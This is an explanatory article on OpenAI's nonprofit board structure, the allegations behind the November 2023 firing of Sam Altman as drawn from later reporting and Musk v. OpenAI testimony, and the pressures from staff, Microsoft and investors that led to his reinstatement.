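# OpenAI's nonprofit board and the November 2023 firing and reinstatement of Sam Altman

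## OpenAI's nonprofit board and its powers before the firing

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023, the board of the charity that controlled the company fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI announced that the board "no longer has confidence in his ability to continue leading OpenAI". Almost all the staff then threatened to quit, and within five days the directors had agreed to take Altman back and give up most of their seats.

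Four board members decided to fire Altman. They did not need permission from investors, who were about to value the business at about $86 billion, because OpenAI's founders had deliberately set it up that way.

### The charity and the company under it

Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. They meant its board to serve as a check on the organization. In a November 2015 email to Musk, which OpenAI has since published, Altman proposed bylaws requiring staff to get the board's consent before releasing any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". The bylaws it adopted in January 2016 contain no such clause, but they give the directors all of the corporation's powers, including control over releases.

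Donations did not bring in enough money. OpenAI said that only about $130 million of an original $1 billion pledge ever arrived, according to The Economist's *Non-profit motives* (November 2023). In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, that could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees, explaining that it would need billions of dollars for computing power and talent. It called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company, in which investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed limit and everything above that limit belonged to the nonprofit.

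For the first investors the limit was 100 times the money they put in. TechCrunch gave an example at the time: someone who invested $10 million would reach the cap only once the stake had produced $1 billion. Had it gone on to produce $3 billion, the investor would have kept the first billion and the nonprofit would have received the other two. Later investors negotiated caps of their own, which OpenAI expected to be lower. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in July 2019, was not part of that first round, according to Fortune (2019). OpenAI afterwards loosened the rule, so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If those rises compound, four of them lift the ceiling in TechCrunch's example from $1 billion to about $2.07 billion. (A restructuring in October 2025 replaced the capped stakes with ordinary shares.)

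By 2023 the single partnership had become a chain of companies, which TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* lays out from the top down:

- OpenAI, Inc., the charity, sat at the top. Its directors were the nonprofit board.
- The charity wholly owned OpenAI GP LLC, through which it controlled the business.
- A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and outside investors, and owned most of the company below it.
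- OpenAI Global, LLC was the capped-profit company. Microsoft had a minority economic interest in it.

Fortune (2023) reviewed a corporate map from late 2022 showing that the nonprofit had full governance rights, while investors had a share of the profits but no influence. Even Microsoft, which had raised its commitment to $13 billion, had no seat on the board, according to OPB's *How OpenAI’s origins explain the Sam Altman drama* (2023). The board also decided when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. Microsoft's licence covered only technology short of AGI.

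OpenAI told anyone who took a stake that its mission came before profit. The operating agreement of one holding vehicle, Aestas, LLC (2023), opens with a notice, headed "IMPORTANT", that the duty to the mission and to the principles of OpenAI's charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, and it could reinvest all of its cash flow without owing its members anything. In the agreement for OpenAI Global, OpenAI advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play after AGI.

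Employees' stakes also carried restrictions. Under the standard Aestas terms, nothing vested in the first year, a quarter vested on the first anniversary, and the rest vested monthly over the next three years. Holders could not sell without the company's consent, and a departing holder who did not sign a general release of claims within 60 days lost the entire stake. Employees, like investors, had a lot of money that depended on decisions they could not vote on.

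Contracts gave the mission priority over profit in these companies. Not For Private Gain, a critique of OpenAI's later restructuring plans by legal experts, emphasised this point. Investors who signed the contracts agreed in advance that the directors could make decisions that lost them money.

### What the directors could do, and for whom

Company directors normally owe the company and its shareholders a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to put another party's interests before their own. OpenAI instead states in its charter, a public statement of principles, that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". How a court would treat that statement is unclear. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) observed that OpenAI's directors still owed the usual duties, including loyalty, to the nonprofit corporation on whose board they sat, and asked what loyalty to such a corporation means.

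Conventionally, a charity's directors owe loyalty to its purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, took that view as a paid expert for Musk in Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit over whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, which a jury in Oakland heard in April and May 2026. He testified that a nonprofit has no owners, that its directors owe it care, loyalty and fidelity to the mission, and that one of their main jobs is to choose and evaluate the chief executive, whom they may dismiss if they conclude that he or she is not advancing the mission (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). This testimony did not rely on the facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume for his further opinions about OpenAI.

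Only the directors could remove a director, so investors had little recourse if they disliked the result. Shareholders can usually vote out a board they think has blundered, but Fortune (2023) pointed out that OpenAI's backers could not.

The mechanics are in the bylaws of January 2016, which OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) put on file with California's attorney general. Under them the directors wear two hats. They are the board, and they are also the corporation's only "members", roughly the nonprofit counterpart of shareholders. The rules for acting quickly differ between the two:

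| | Acting as the board | Acting as the members |
|---|---|---|
| Without a meeting | Every director must consent in writing | A majority of all members may consent in writing, without notice |
| At a special meeting | 48 hours' notice by phone or email, then a majority of those present | Same rules as the board |
| Relevant power | Remove any officer, with or without cause | Elect directors, remove them with or without cause, amend the bylaws |

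This let a majority remove directors quickly, without their agreement or advance notice. Altman, the chief executive, and his ally Greg Brockman, the board's chairman, were both directors. Either could have blocked a unanimous written consent of the board, and both would have had to receive notice of a meeting. But four of the six directors could sign a members' consent removing both men from the board. Those four would then be the entire board and could dismiss Altman as chief executive by unanimous written consent, again without notice.

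That route comes from the 2016 text, which may not have been in force in 2023. The text allows at most seven directors, but OpenAI listed eight by March 2019, so the directors must have amended or ignored it. Schizer's analysis for the court does support the main point, that a simple majority of the nonprofit board could fire the chief executive before October 2025, according to a summary in *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) from the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks.

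Under rules OpenAI announced in 2019, only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the capped-profit company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. OpenAI gave the example of payouts to investors and employees, and did not mention votes on who should run the company. The bylaws covered contracts between OpenAI and a director, or a firm in which a director had an interest. Such a contract could be valid if the director disclosed the interest and a majority of the disinterested directors approved it in good faith, or if the terms were fair to OpenAI. Neither set of rules covered a director's friendships, outlook or work for a rival.

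### From nine directors to six

*A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber wrote the day after the firing, lists who had sat on the board and when, based mostly on tax filings and archived web pages. The dates below follow that timeline, except for the date of McCauley's arrival, which comes from the trial.

| Director | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | December 2015 | 17 November 2023 |
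| Elon Musk | December 2015 | February 2018 |
| Holden Karnofsky | March 2017 | Autumn 2021 |
| Greg Brockman | By end of 2017 | 17 November 2023 |
| Ilya Sutskever | By end of 2017 | Serving at the firing |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 | January 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | Serving at the firing |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 | November 2019 |
| Tasha McCauley | November 2018 | Serving at the firing |
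| Shivon Zilis | 2019 or 2020 | March 2023 |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 | July 2023 |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 | Serving at the firing |

(OpenAI named Zilis as a director in March 2019, but its tax filing for that year lists Yoon instead.)

Karnofsky founded Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and joined the board as part of the grant. He resigned because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a rival AI company. His resignation left the board with nine directors from late 2021 until the start of 2023.

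Three directors then left within seven months. Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn and a Microsoft director, cited possible conflicts with his investments, though Semafor later reported that he was privately unhappy to leave. Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, gave no public reason. She had twins with Musk in 2021 and kept his paternity secret while on OpenAI's board. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) described this connection as central to her later testimony. Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left to run for president.

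In 2022 the board had nine members, so the four directors who fired Altman would have been one vote short of a majority. By November 2023 it had six members, and four votes were enough. Sutskever later testified that he had been waiting for a board on which a majority might go against Altman.

Loeber thought the firing would have been less likely if even one of the three departed directors had stayed. One more director might have persuaded a colleague or warned Altman, but could not have blocked the firing by voting against it, because four is also a majority of seven. Two more could have blocked it by forcing a four-four tie.

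The directors tried to fill the vacant seats. They vetted four candidates for one position but could not agree on any of them, Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in The New York Times in November 2023, citing two people familiar with the board's deliberations. The stalemate hardened the divide between Altman and Brockman on one side and other directors on the other. As the board shrank, agreement became less likely because each new director could have decided who controlled OpenAI.

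In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi attributes this to Altman's carelessness. By Zvi's count, five of the nine directors were loyal to Altman even without Sutskever, and Altman let three of them leave without replacing them. If that count is right, Altman had less time to elect replacements than it suggests. After Hoffman left, Altman's side had four of eight votes and needed Sutskever's to elect anyone. Once Hurd had left too, even Sutskever's vote would have produced only a three-three tie. The count is also generous, since it seems to include Zilis, whose closest tie was to Musk.

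### The six who remained

Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI. Altman ran the company and had sat on the board since its founding. Brockman, a co-founder, was its president and chaired the board. Sutskever, another co-founder, was chief scientist and had worked closely with Altman for eight years.

The other three directors were independent and did not work for OpenAI. Even together, they had only half the votes, so they needed one of the insiders for a majority.

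D'Angelo was chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora and had been Facebook's chief technology officer. Quora had by then launched Poe, a chat service that ran partly on OpenAI's models and partly competed with its products. Loeber argued that D'Angelo should have resigned when he started working on Poe, but added that he was not accusing any director of acting on a conflict of interest. This is the most substantial complaint about the independent directors, because Quora could gain or lose from OpenAI's decisions. D'Angelo was the only one of the four who kept a seat when Altman returned.

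Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and had earlier advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, according to CNBC's *Sam Altman's back*. That autumn she had also co-written a paper that Altman took as an attack on OpenAI.

McCauley was a robotics engineer and entrepreneur who had run GeoSim Systems, a 3D-mapping start-up. She and Toner both sat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation that Open Philanthropy had largely funded. Loeber argued that this made their votes too predictable for a board of six. Others made the same complaint about their ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its money and effort into AI risk. Foley & Lardner saw no apparent conflict of interest in the firing, unless the directors had mainly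 wanted to entrench themselves as an "effective altruist" bloc. Having a shared outlook is less serious than having a competing business, and it could explain at most two of the four votes.

In a video deposition shown to the Oakland jury on 7 May 2026, McCauley said that when she joined the board she was "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit "structured to resist pressure from investors". But the structure worked only if the company's leaders kept the board informed, and she described growing doubts about whether the board was exercising meaningful oversight of the for-profit business. Toner similarly said in her deposition that she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things", as quoted in the Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. Both women had voted to fire Altman, so neither was a neutral witness.

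The bylaws entitled each director to examine the corporation's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to the job. But a director has to know a document exists before she can ask for it, and directors with full-time jobs elsewhere learn most of what they know about a company from the person who runs it. McCauley testified that, by the autumn of 2023, the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

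## Why four directors decided to fire Altman

The four directors gave almost no reasons at the time. OpenAI announced on 17 November 2023 that a "deliberative review process" by the board had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the directors in doing their job, but it gave no examples. The next day Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the decision was a response to a breakdown in communication, not to malfeasance or to anything in the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Lightcap was not a director and had no part in the decision. On 19 November the directors wrote to staff that Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company.

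Most of the evidence about the directors' reasons came out after the firing. Toner gave an account on the podcast The TED AI Show in May 2024, two books followed in 2025, and several of the people involved then testified under oath in Musk v. OpenAI. Toner testified that the directors had no single cause for the firing but spoke of "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified to "a toxic culture of lying", according to The Ringer (2026).

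Altman denied this under oath on 12 May 2026. He said there had been "misunderstandings", but "I was not trying to deceive the board", ABC7 News reported. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and blamed miscommunication and a breakdown in trust, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he answered "I do not think so", DW reported. Altman mostly answered in general terms, and said he was not aware of some of the specific accusations. His lawyers later objected to this line of questioning in a court filing, Tech Brew noted.

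### The charges

The oldest charge is that Altman did not tell the board about ChatGPT before OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the directors learned of the launch on social media, the Daily Journal reported. She had already said on the podcast that they learned of it on Twitter. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis is not an impartial witness because of her ties to Musk, but her account is consistent with Toner's.

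Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, replied to Toner in The Economist in May 2024. They said OpenAI had released ChatGPT as a research project, using a model that had already been available for more than eight months. That may explain why nobody at the company thought the launch needed a board discussion, but it does not contradict Toner. The directors kept Altman on for almost a year after the launch, so the launch alone cannot explain the firing.

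The second charge concerns the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund that carried OpenAI's name but legally belonged to Altman. Toner complained on the podcast that Altman never told the board he owned the fund, while presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, investigated the firing for her book *The Optimist* (2025). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of her reporting, describes the directors' surprise at learning that OpenAI's investors would receive none of the fund's profits. Altman replied that he did not benefit from the fund. He also said the arrangement was temporary and made for tax reasons, according to Zvi's longer summary of Hagey's account. In March 2024, OpenAI transferred control of the fund to Ian Hathaway, one of the fund's partners.

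If Altman made no money from the fund, the complaint is about disclosure, which still mattered to this board because its conflict-of-interest rules relied on directors declaring their interests. At the trial, Altman said he had fully disclosed his conflicts and recused himself where appropriate. He also admitted holding an indirect stake in OpenAI through an investment by the start-up incubator Y Combinator, although he had told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity.

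Hagey reported that in the winter of 2022 Altman told the directors that a safety committee run jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later found that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. The two summaries of Hagey differ on Altman's role in the test. Zvi wrote that Altman "allowed" it, while *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* faults him only for not reporting it. The misreported approvals are more serious for a board than the unreported test, because directors can make allowances for an omission but can hardly supervise an executive who gives them wrong answers. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

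The fourth charge is that Altman set his executives against each other. Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, testified by video that he was "creating chaos" by "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". She said he had sometimes deceived her and had undermined her in her job. In his deposition of 1 October 2025, Sutskever accused Altman of telling him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Hagey writes that Altman had promised each man that he could direct OpenAI's research, and that the confusion wasted months of work.

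Hagey also reported that when Murati complained about Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until Murati said she would not take her feedback to the board. Sutskever called this "subtle retaliation".

Of the charges against him, Altman has come closest to accepting this one. Ronan Farrow, who investigated him for The New Yorker with Andrew Marantz, said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman admitted he had had some problems of this kind, attributed them to being a people pleaser, and said he had changed. Farrow found that explanation more plausible than the view that Altman is a Machiavellian schemer. Someone can tell two colleagues what each wants to hear without planning to deceive either of them, though the effect on the colleagues may be just as bad.

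### GPT-4 Turbo and the deployment safety board

The best-documented episode concerns GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. OpenAI had a deployment safety board to review new models before release. Murati said under oath that Altman told her the legal department had decided a new model did not need this review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo.

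Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who ran the legal department, and testified that his account did not match Altman's. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman had told her the truth, she answered "No", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She also described the difference between the two men more mildly, as a "misalignment". Hagey reported that Kwon denied having said what Altman attributed to him.

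Sutskever included the episode in his memo to the directors, under a heading that accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion. Every screenshot in that section came from Murati, and Sutskever did not speak to Kwon. When OpenAI's lawyer questioned him in 2025, he could not say whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the safety review or whether Altman had supported or opposed one. "In hindsight, I realize that I didn't know it," he said. He said that nothing he had learned since had changed his view of what happened, but that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

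Murati had first-hand knowledge of what Altman and Kwon told her, and has now sworn to it. Her evidence strongly supports the claim that Altman misreported a legal opinion, but it does not show whether he did so deliberately or had misunderstood something Kwon told him. It also does not show that the model was unsafe or that skipping the review was wrong. Zvi, who firmly backs the board, thought skipping the review would have been defensible and objected only to the false account of the lawyer's advice.

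### How Sutskever built the case

Toner said the decision began when Sutskever confided his concerns about Altman to her. The two had not often spoken that year. Discussions with McCauley and D'Angelo followed. Toner said on the podcast that in October 2023 two executives told the directors about their experiences with Altman, used the phrase "psychological abuse", and backed up some of their stories with screenshots.

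According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever testified that he gathered evidence for about a year. His deposition suggests a less organised effort. He said he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year, but that "planning" was the wrong word because the old board would never have agreed. He wrote the memo only after the independent directors asked for it. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, who asked whether he had screenshots.

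Murati had given Sutskever most or all of the screenshots in his memo about Altman. The memo began by saying that Altman "exhibits a consistent pattern of lying", and Sutskever testified that he thought the right response was "termination". He sent it only to the three independent directors, using a form of disappearing email because he was afraid of leaks. He kept it from Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He also sent the directors a critical memo about Brockman.

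Lawyers in the deposition described the document about Altman as 52 pages long, while The New Yorker put the material at roughly 70 pages. Judging only from these figures, the magazine probably also counted the second memo, about Brockman, which would then be about 18 pages long.

Sutskever said he had been "pretty careful" with the memo, but OpenAI's lawyer got him to concede a good deal:

- He had suggested that the directors talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He did not know whether they had, and never discussed it with them.
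- He named Peter Welinder, another colleague, as a witness. As far as he knew, neither he nor any other director spoke to Welinder.
- He described meetings between Altman and Murati that Diane Yoon of human resources had attended, but did not ask Yoon about them. "It didn't occur to me," he said.
- He wrote that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this after a conversation with Lightcap, and Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Paul Graham, Y Combinator's co-founder, has denied that it fired Altman, and says that Altman agreed to hand over the incubator in order to run OpenAI full-time.

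In the memo, Sutskever also criticized Altman's handling of Dario Amodei, who later became the head of Anthropic. While at OpenAI, Amodei had wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought those demands were unfair, and he faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. This was an odd complaint to include in a memo about lying, since it concerned indecision.

Asking more people would have increased the risk that Altman found out, and Toner has said the directors feared he would do everything he could to stop them. But Sutskever did not give secrecy as his reason for leaving his colleagues out. He also called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. That description is hard to reconcile with the "deliberative review" in the public announcement.

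The memo, Hagey's reporting and the trial testimony are not three independent sources on how Altman treated executives, because so much of their content came from Murati. If she misjudged Altman, all three are affected. But the directors could check the charges about ChatGPT, the Startup Fund and the GPT-4 approvals by comparing what Altman had told them with what they later found out. Sutskever also told the jury that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, even though he had a financial reason to protect OpenAI, with a stake that he valued at about $7 billion.

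Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Murati testified that she wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, and that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification when they fired him. Both accounts may be true. She could have wanted the board to rein Altman in but not dismiss him, and Sutskever may have mistaken her complaints for support for his removal.

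### "Decoding Intentions" and the attempt to remove Toner

While the directors were hearing these complaints, Altman was trying to get Toner off the board. In October 2023 she and two colleagues at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper on how governments and companies can make their intentions about AI believable. The paper's answer was "costly signals", which CSET describes as pledges or commitments that would harm the sender politically, reputationally or financially if it backed down. That risk gives observers more reason to believe them than a promise that is easy to break.

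"Decoding Intentions" used OpenAI and Anthropic as examples. OpenAI had published a "system card" describing the risks of GPT-4, which researchers received well. But the paper described the card as less successful as a signal of the company's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it and appeared to spur "frantic corner-cutting" at other companies. Anthropic had held back its own chatbot, Claude, until a competitor released something similarly capable. The delay was a costly signal in the paper's sense because Anthropic gave up the advantage of going first and could not get it back later.

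This took up a small part of a paper written mainly for policymakers, but one of its three authors, Toner, sat on OpenAI's board. Metz, Mickle and Isaac reported in November 2023 that Altman had reprimanded Toner. He told colleagues that the paper was dangerous to the company while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the paper as academic analysis. Sutskever sided with Altman about the paper. He testified that he found it a strange thing for her to write and "not far from obviously inappropriate", and that he discussed her departure with Altman and supported it "at least at one point".

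According to Hagey, Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley also thought Toner should leave. McCauley had not said this. Her view mattered because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever needed a fourth vote to remove Toner. Hagey treated this as the worst of the alleged lies, and Zvi thought it was enough on its own to justify firing Altman. Toner made a more general accusation under oath, describing Altman's "habit of putting words in other people's mouths to get people where he wanted". Altman's side told The New Yorker in December 2023 that he had been "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but had not tried to manipulate the board.

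Toner had an obvious personal interest in the outcome, because she would have lost her seat if Altman had succeeded. Anyone who suspects the directors of entrenching themselves can cite this episode. She said on the podcast that the attempt happened in late October, when the directors were already seriously discussing firing him. Sutskever testified that he had considered firing Altman for a year, which supports her account of the order of events. Sutskever also voted with Toner even though he had recently been willing to remove her, which counts against the entrenchment theory. The episode probably made the directors more certain and more hurried, but it did not start their discussions.

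### Other explanations

Five days after the firing, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a powerful discovery, which some staff linked to a project called Q* (pronounced "Q star"). The system could reportedly solve school-level mathematics problems, and some at OpenAI saw it as a step towards AGI. Reuters's sources described the letter as one of several factors in the firing. The theory that the discovery had prompted the firing spread quickly because it explained the suddenness of the decision and the silence afterwards. Fortune (2024) recalled that "What did Ilya see?" became a common refrain in the AI world.

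A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no role in the firing. The sworn evidence supports this account. Sutskever's memo dealt with how Altman treated people, and Toner testified that there was no single cause. Marantz also said that he and Farrow had found no smoking gun after interviewing more than a hundred people. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he said he was confident that it would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial", though a departing founder with a large stake might say that anyway. Still, no witness has supported the Q* story under oath, and it is the weakest of the rival explanations.

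Others blamed effective altruism. Toner and McCauley had ties to the movement. Hagey's account opens with a dinner before the firing at which the investor Peter Thiel told Altman that effective altruists had taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" would destroy it. Zvi called this story false and paranoid. He thinks the directors were responding to ordinary executive misconduct, and that Altman's allies spread the effective altruism explanation to discredit them. Zvi shares many of the movement's worries about AI, so he is not a neutral judge. But the effective altruism explanation also doesn't account for Sutskever, who started the process, or D'Angelo, who probably asked for the screenshots.

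The third explanation, a dispute over speed and commerce, is better supported. The journalist Karen Hao interviewed about 90 current and former employees for *Empire of AI* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Hao attributed much of the responsibility for the firing to Sutskever and Murati, and linked it to their concern that Altman was fixated on paying the bills. In an extract that Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* summarised, Hao wrote that Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". She quoted Sutskever telling the three independent directors that Altman was not "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI".

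That fits the GPT-4 Turbo episode, and it makes Lightcap's assurance that the firing had nothing to do with safety practices seem overstated. The directors cared about safety reviews, but in sworn testimony they and Murati mainly described false or missing information, and none of them is on record as wanting to stop a particular product. Commercial pressure may have given Altman a reason to cut corners, but the directors' complaint was that they could not rely on him to tell them when he did.

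Hagey put more weight than Hao on personal conduct and the fight for control. TWiT's *The Optimist's Gambit* quotes her describing "a year-long power struggle about who should be on the board". Their accounts are compatible, since both give Sutskever and Murati central parts, but Hagey supplied most of the specific incidents and Hao more of the worry about what Altman would do with AGI. According to Hagey, the directors told the public so little because they were counting on Murati's support and felt they could not give their evidence without exposing her as its source. They did not tell Murati their reasons either when they asked her to become interim chief executive.

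## From the firing to the reinstatement, 17 to 22 November 2023

### Thursday and Friday

On Thursday 16 November, D'Angelo, McCauley, Sutskever and Toner signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). They told Murati that night, which gave her less than a day to prepare. On Friday she called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer, 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman. Scott wrote to colleagues that Murati "sounded like she had been run over by a truck".

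GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reviewed more than 200 documents, including Scott's email. Many of them are exhibits in Musk v. OpenAI. Musk's lawyers selected the exhibits to support his case, so they are a partial record.

At noon Pacific time the directors fired Altman on a video call, and OpenAI published the announcement immediately. Within half an hour Sutskever told Brockman, on another call, that he had lost his board seat and his position as chair. The directors left Brockman his job as president, but he resigned that evening. So did Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and two other researchers, Aleksander Mądry and Szymon Sidor.

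At a staff meeting that afternoon, Sutskever defended the decision and denied that it was a hostile takeover. He later testified that he had not expected employees to "feel strongly either way", but Scott wrote that weekend that a "whole horde" of them had contacted Altman and Brockman to say they would resign.

Nadella was annoyed as well as surprised. He told the Oakland jury in May 2026 that someone on the board should have contacted him beforehand, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and that the directors never clearly explained their reasons to him. He suggested "jealousies" as a possible reason and called the affair "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. Nadella was defending Microsoft, which Musk was also suing, but the directors' public statements were just as uninformative. Hagey reported that they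 were protecting Murati as their source. That left Murati best placed to explain the firing to the staff, but she did not explain it.

OpenAI's executives met the directors after the firing and told them that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever testified that Toner said the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission, and that she put it "even more directly than that". He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree, but at that point his answer was "definitely" no.

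Toner's position is defensible in principle, because the directors' duty was to the charity's purpose, and a charity can conclude that its business is doing more harm than good. But it was damaging to say this to people whose jobs and savings depended on that business, especially when the directors had not told them what Altman had done.

### Why a board nobody could outvote was vulnerable

Nobody outside the board could vote out the four directors, who kept their full legal authority throughout the five days. But the main asset of the company they controlled was its staff, who could leave.

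A threat of mass resignation is normally hard to carry out because each employee has to find a new job, give up unvested shares and trust that colleagues will go too. Microsoft began to remove those obstacles on Saturday. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 a.m. that he had "one idea". That evening he forwarded a message from Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, and Altman replied "kk". Smith had prepared a new subsidiary called Microsoft RAI Inc. (for "responsible artificial intelligence"), with the papers ready to file when the state office opened on Monday.

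Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had estimated the cost of hiring OpenAI's staff at about $25 billion, which would cover their pay and the unvested equity they would leave behind. That averages about $32 million for each of roughly 770 employees, though individual holdings must have varied a great deal.

Microsoft could also keep using much of what those employees had built. Piedmont Exedra, a Bay Area news site, reported from the trial that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology and the right to place 20 of its own people inside the company. Nadella testified that if OpenAI imploded, "It all just doesn't disappear." An expert quoted by Fortune at the time said the board had in effect handed OpenAI's intellectual property to Microsoft.

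Microsoft still had a lot to lose. Nadella described the partnership as "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". He said in his deposition that hiring the team "was definitely not my preferred thing", but he thought it would be worse if they went to a competitor. At trial he said he had also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company. The job offer therefore protected Microsoft if the team left OpenAI, and it was an effective threat to the board because Microsoft was prepared to go through with it.

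The third source of pressure was a tender offer, a planned deal in which employees could sell their shares to outside investors. A group led by the venture firm Thrive Capital was going to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, according to Heeter and Clark's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*. If current employees had sold all of the first $1 billion, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each. The offer was due to close in early December, and the investors had not yet wired the money. Fortune (2023) called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees could not sell to another buyer without the company's consent.

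Investors also lobbied for Altman's return. Reports that weekend named Thrive, Sequoia Capital and Tiger Global among them. They could not give the directors orders, but Thrive could decline to buy the shares.

### Saturday: two sets of talks

At his house in San Francisco, Altman planned his return. The New Yorker later reported that communications consultant Chris Lehane and Airbnb chief executive Brian Chesky helped him. It also reported that he insisted that every director who had voted to remove him should resign.

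By Saturday night The Verge had reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, but had missed a deadline for doing so. Texts that came out at the trial suggest that the directors wavered. Altman complained to Murati that they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Scott asked "For real this time?" when Murati told him on Monday that the board was close to resigning.

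The directors were also talking to Anthropic, Dario Amodei's company. Sutskever testified that the proposal was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The Information noted that this could have put Amodei in charge of both. Sutskever placed the talks on Saturday or Sunday. He said that Toner told the other directors about the idea on a board call, and that Anthropic's leaders, on a call afterwards, expressed "excitement" but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended almost at once.

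Sutskever said he was "very unhappy" about the proposal and that the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Toner disputed this on social media when the deposition became public. According to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she said that she "wasn't the one" who had made the call with Anthropic happen and that she disagreed with his recollection that the others supported a merger. The article also said that Sutskever had identified her as the person who suggested the merger. This overstates his testimony, because he said he did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or Anthropic had approached her.

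Anthropic appears not to have given a public account. Press reports in 2023 said that Dario Amodei had turned the board down, which is compatible with initial interest. According to 97.9 WEVE, Sutskever confirmed at the trial that the directors had met Anthropic about a merger. The meeting is well established, but two people's recollections conflict on how much the directors wanted the deal.

Sutskever did not know what the practical obstacles were, but Microsoft could have been one. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, which GeekWire found in the court filings, gave investors approval rights over "Major Decisions", including any merger. Microsoft had contributed 85% of the money that counted towards those votes, so it had an effective veto. The decisions GeekWire lists do not include choosing a chief executive. If those terms still applied in 2023, the directors could dismiss Altman without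 Microsoft's approval but would have needed it to merge OpenAI with its rival.

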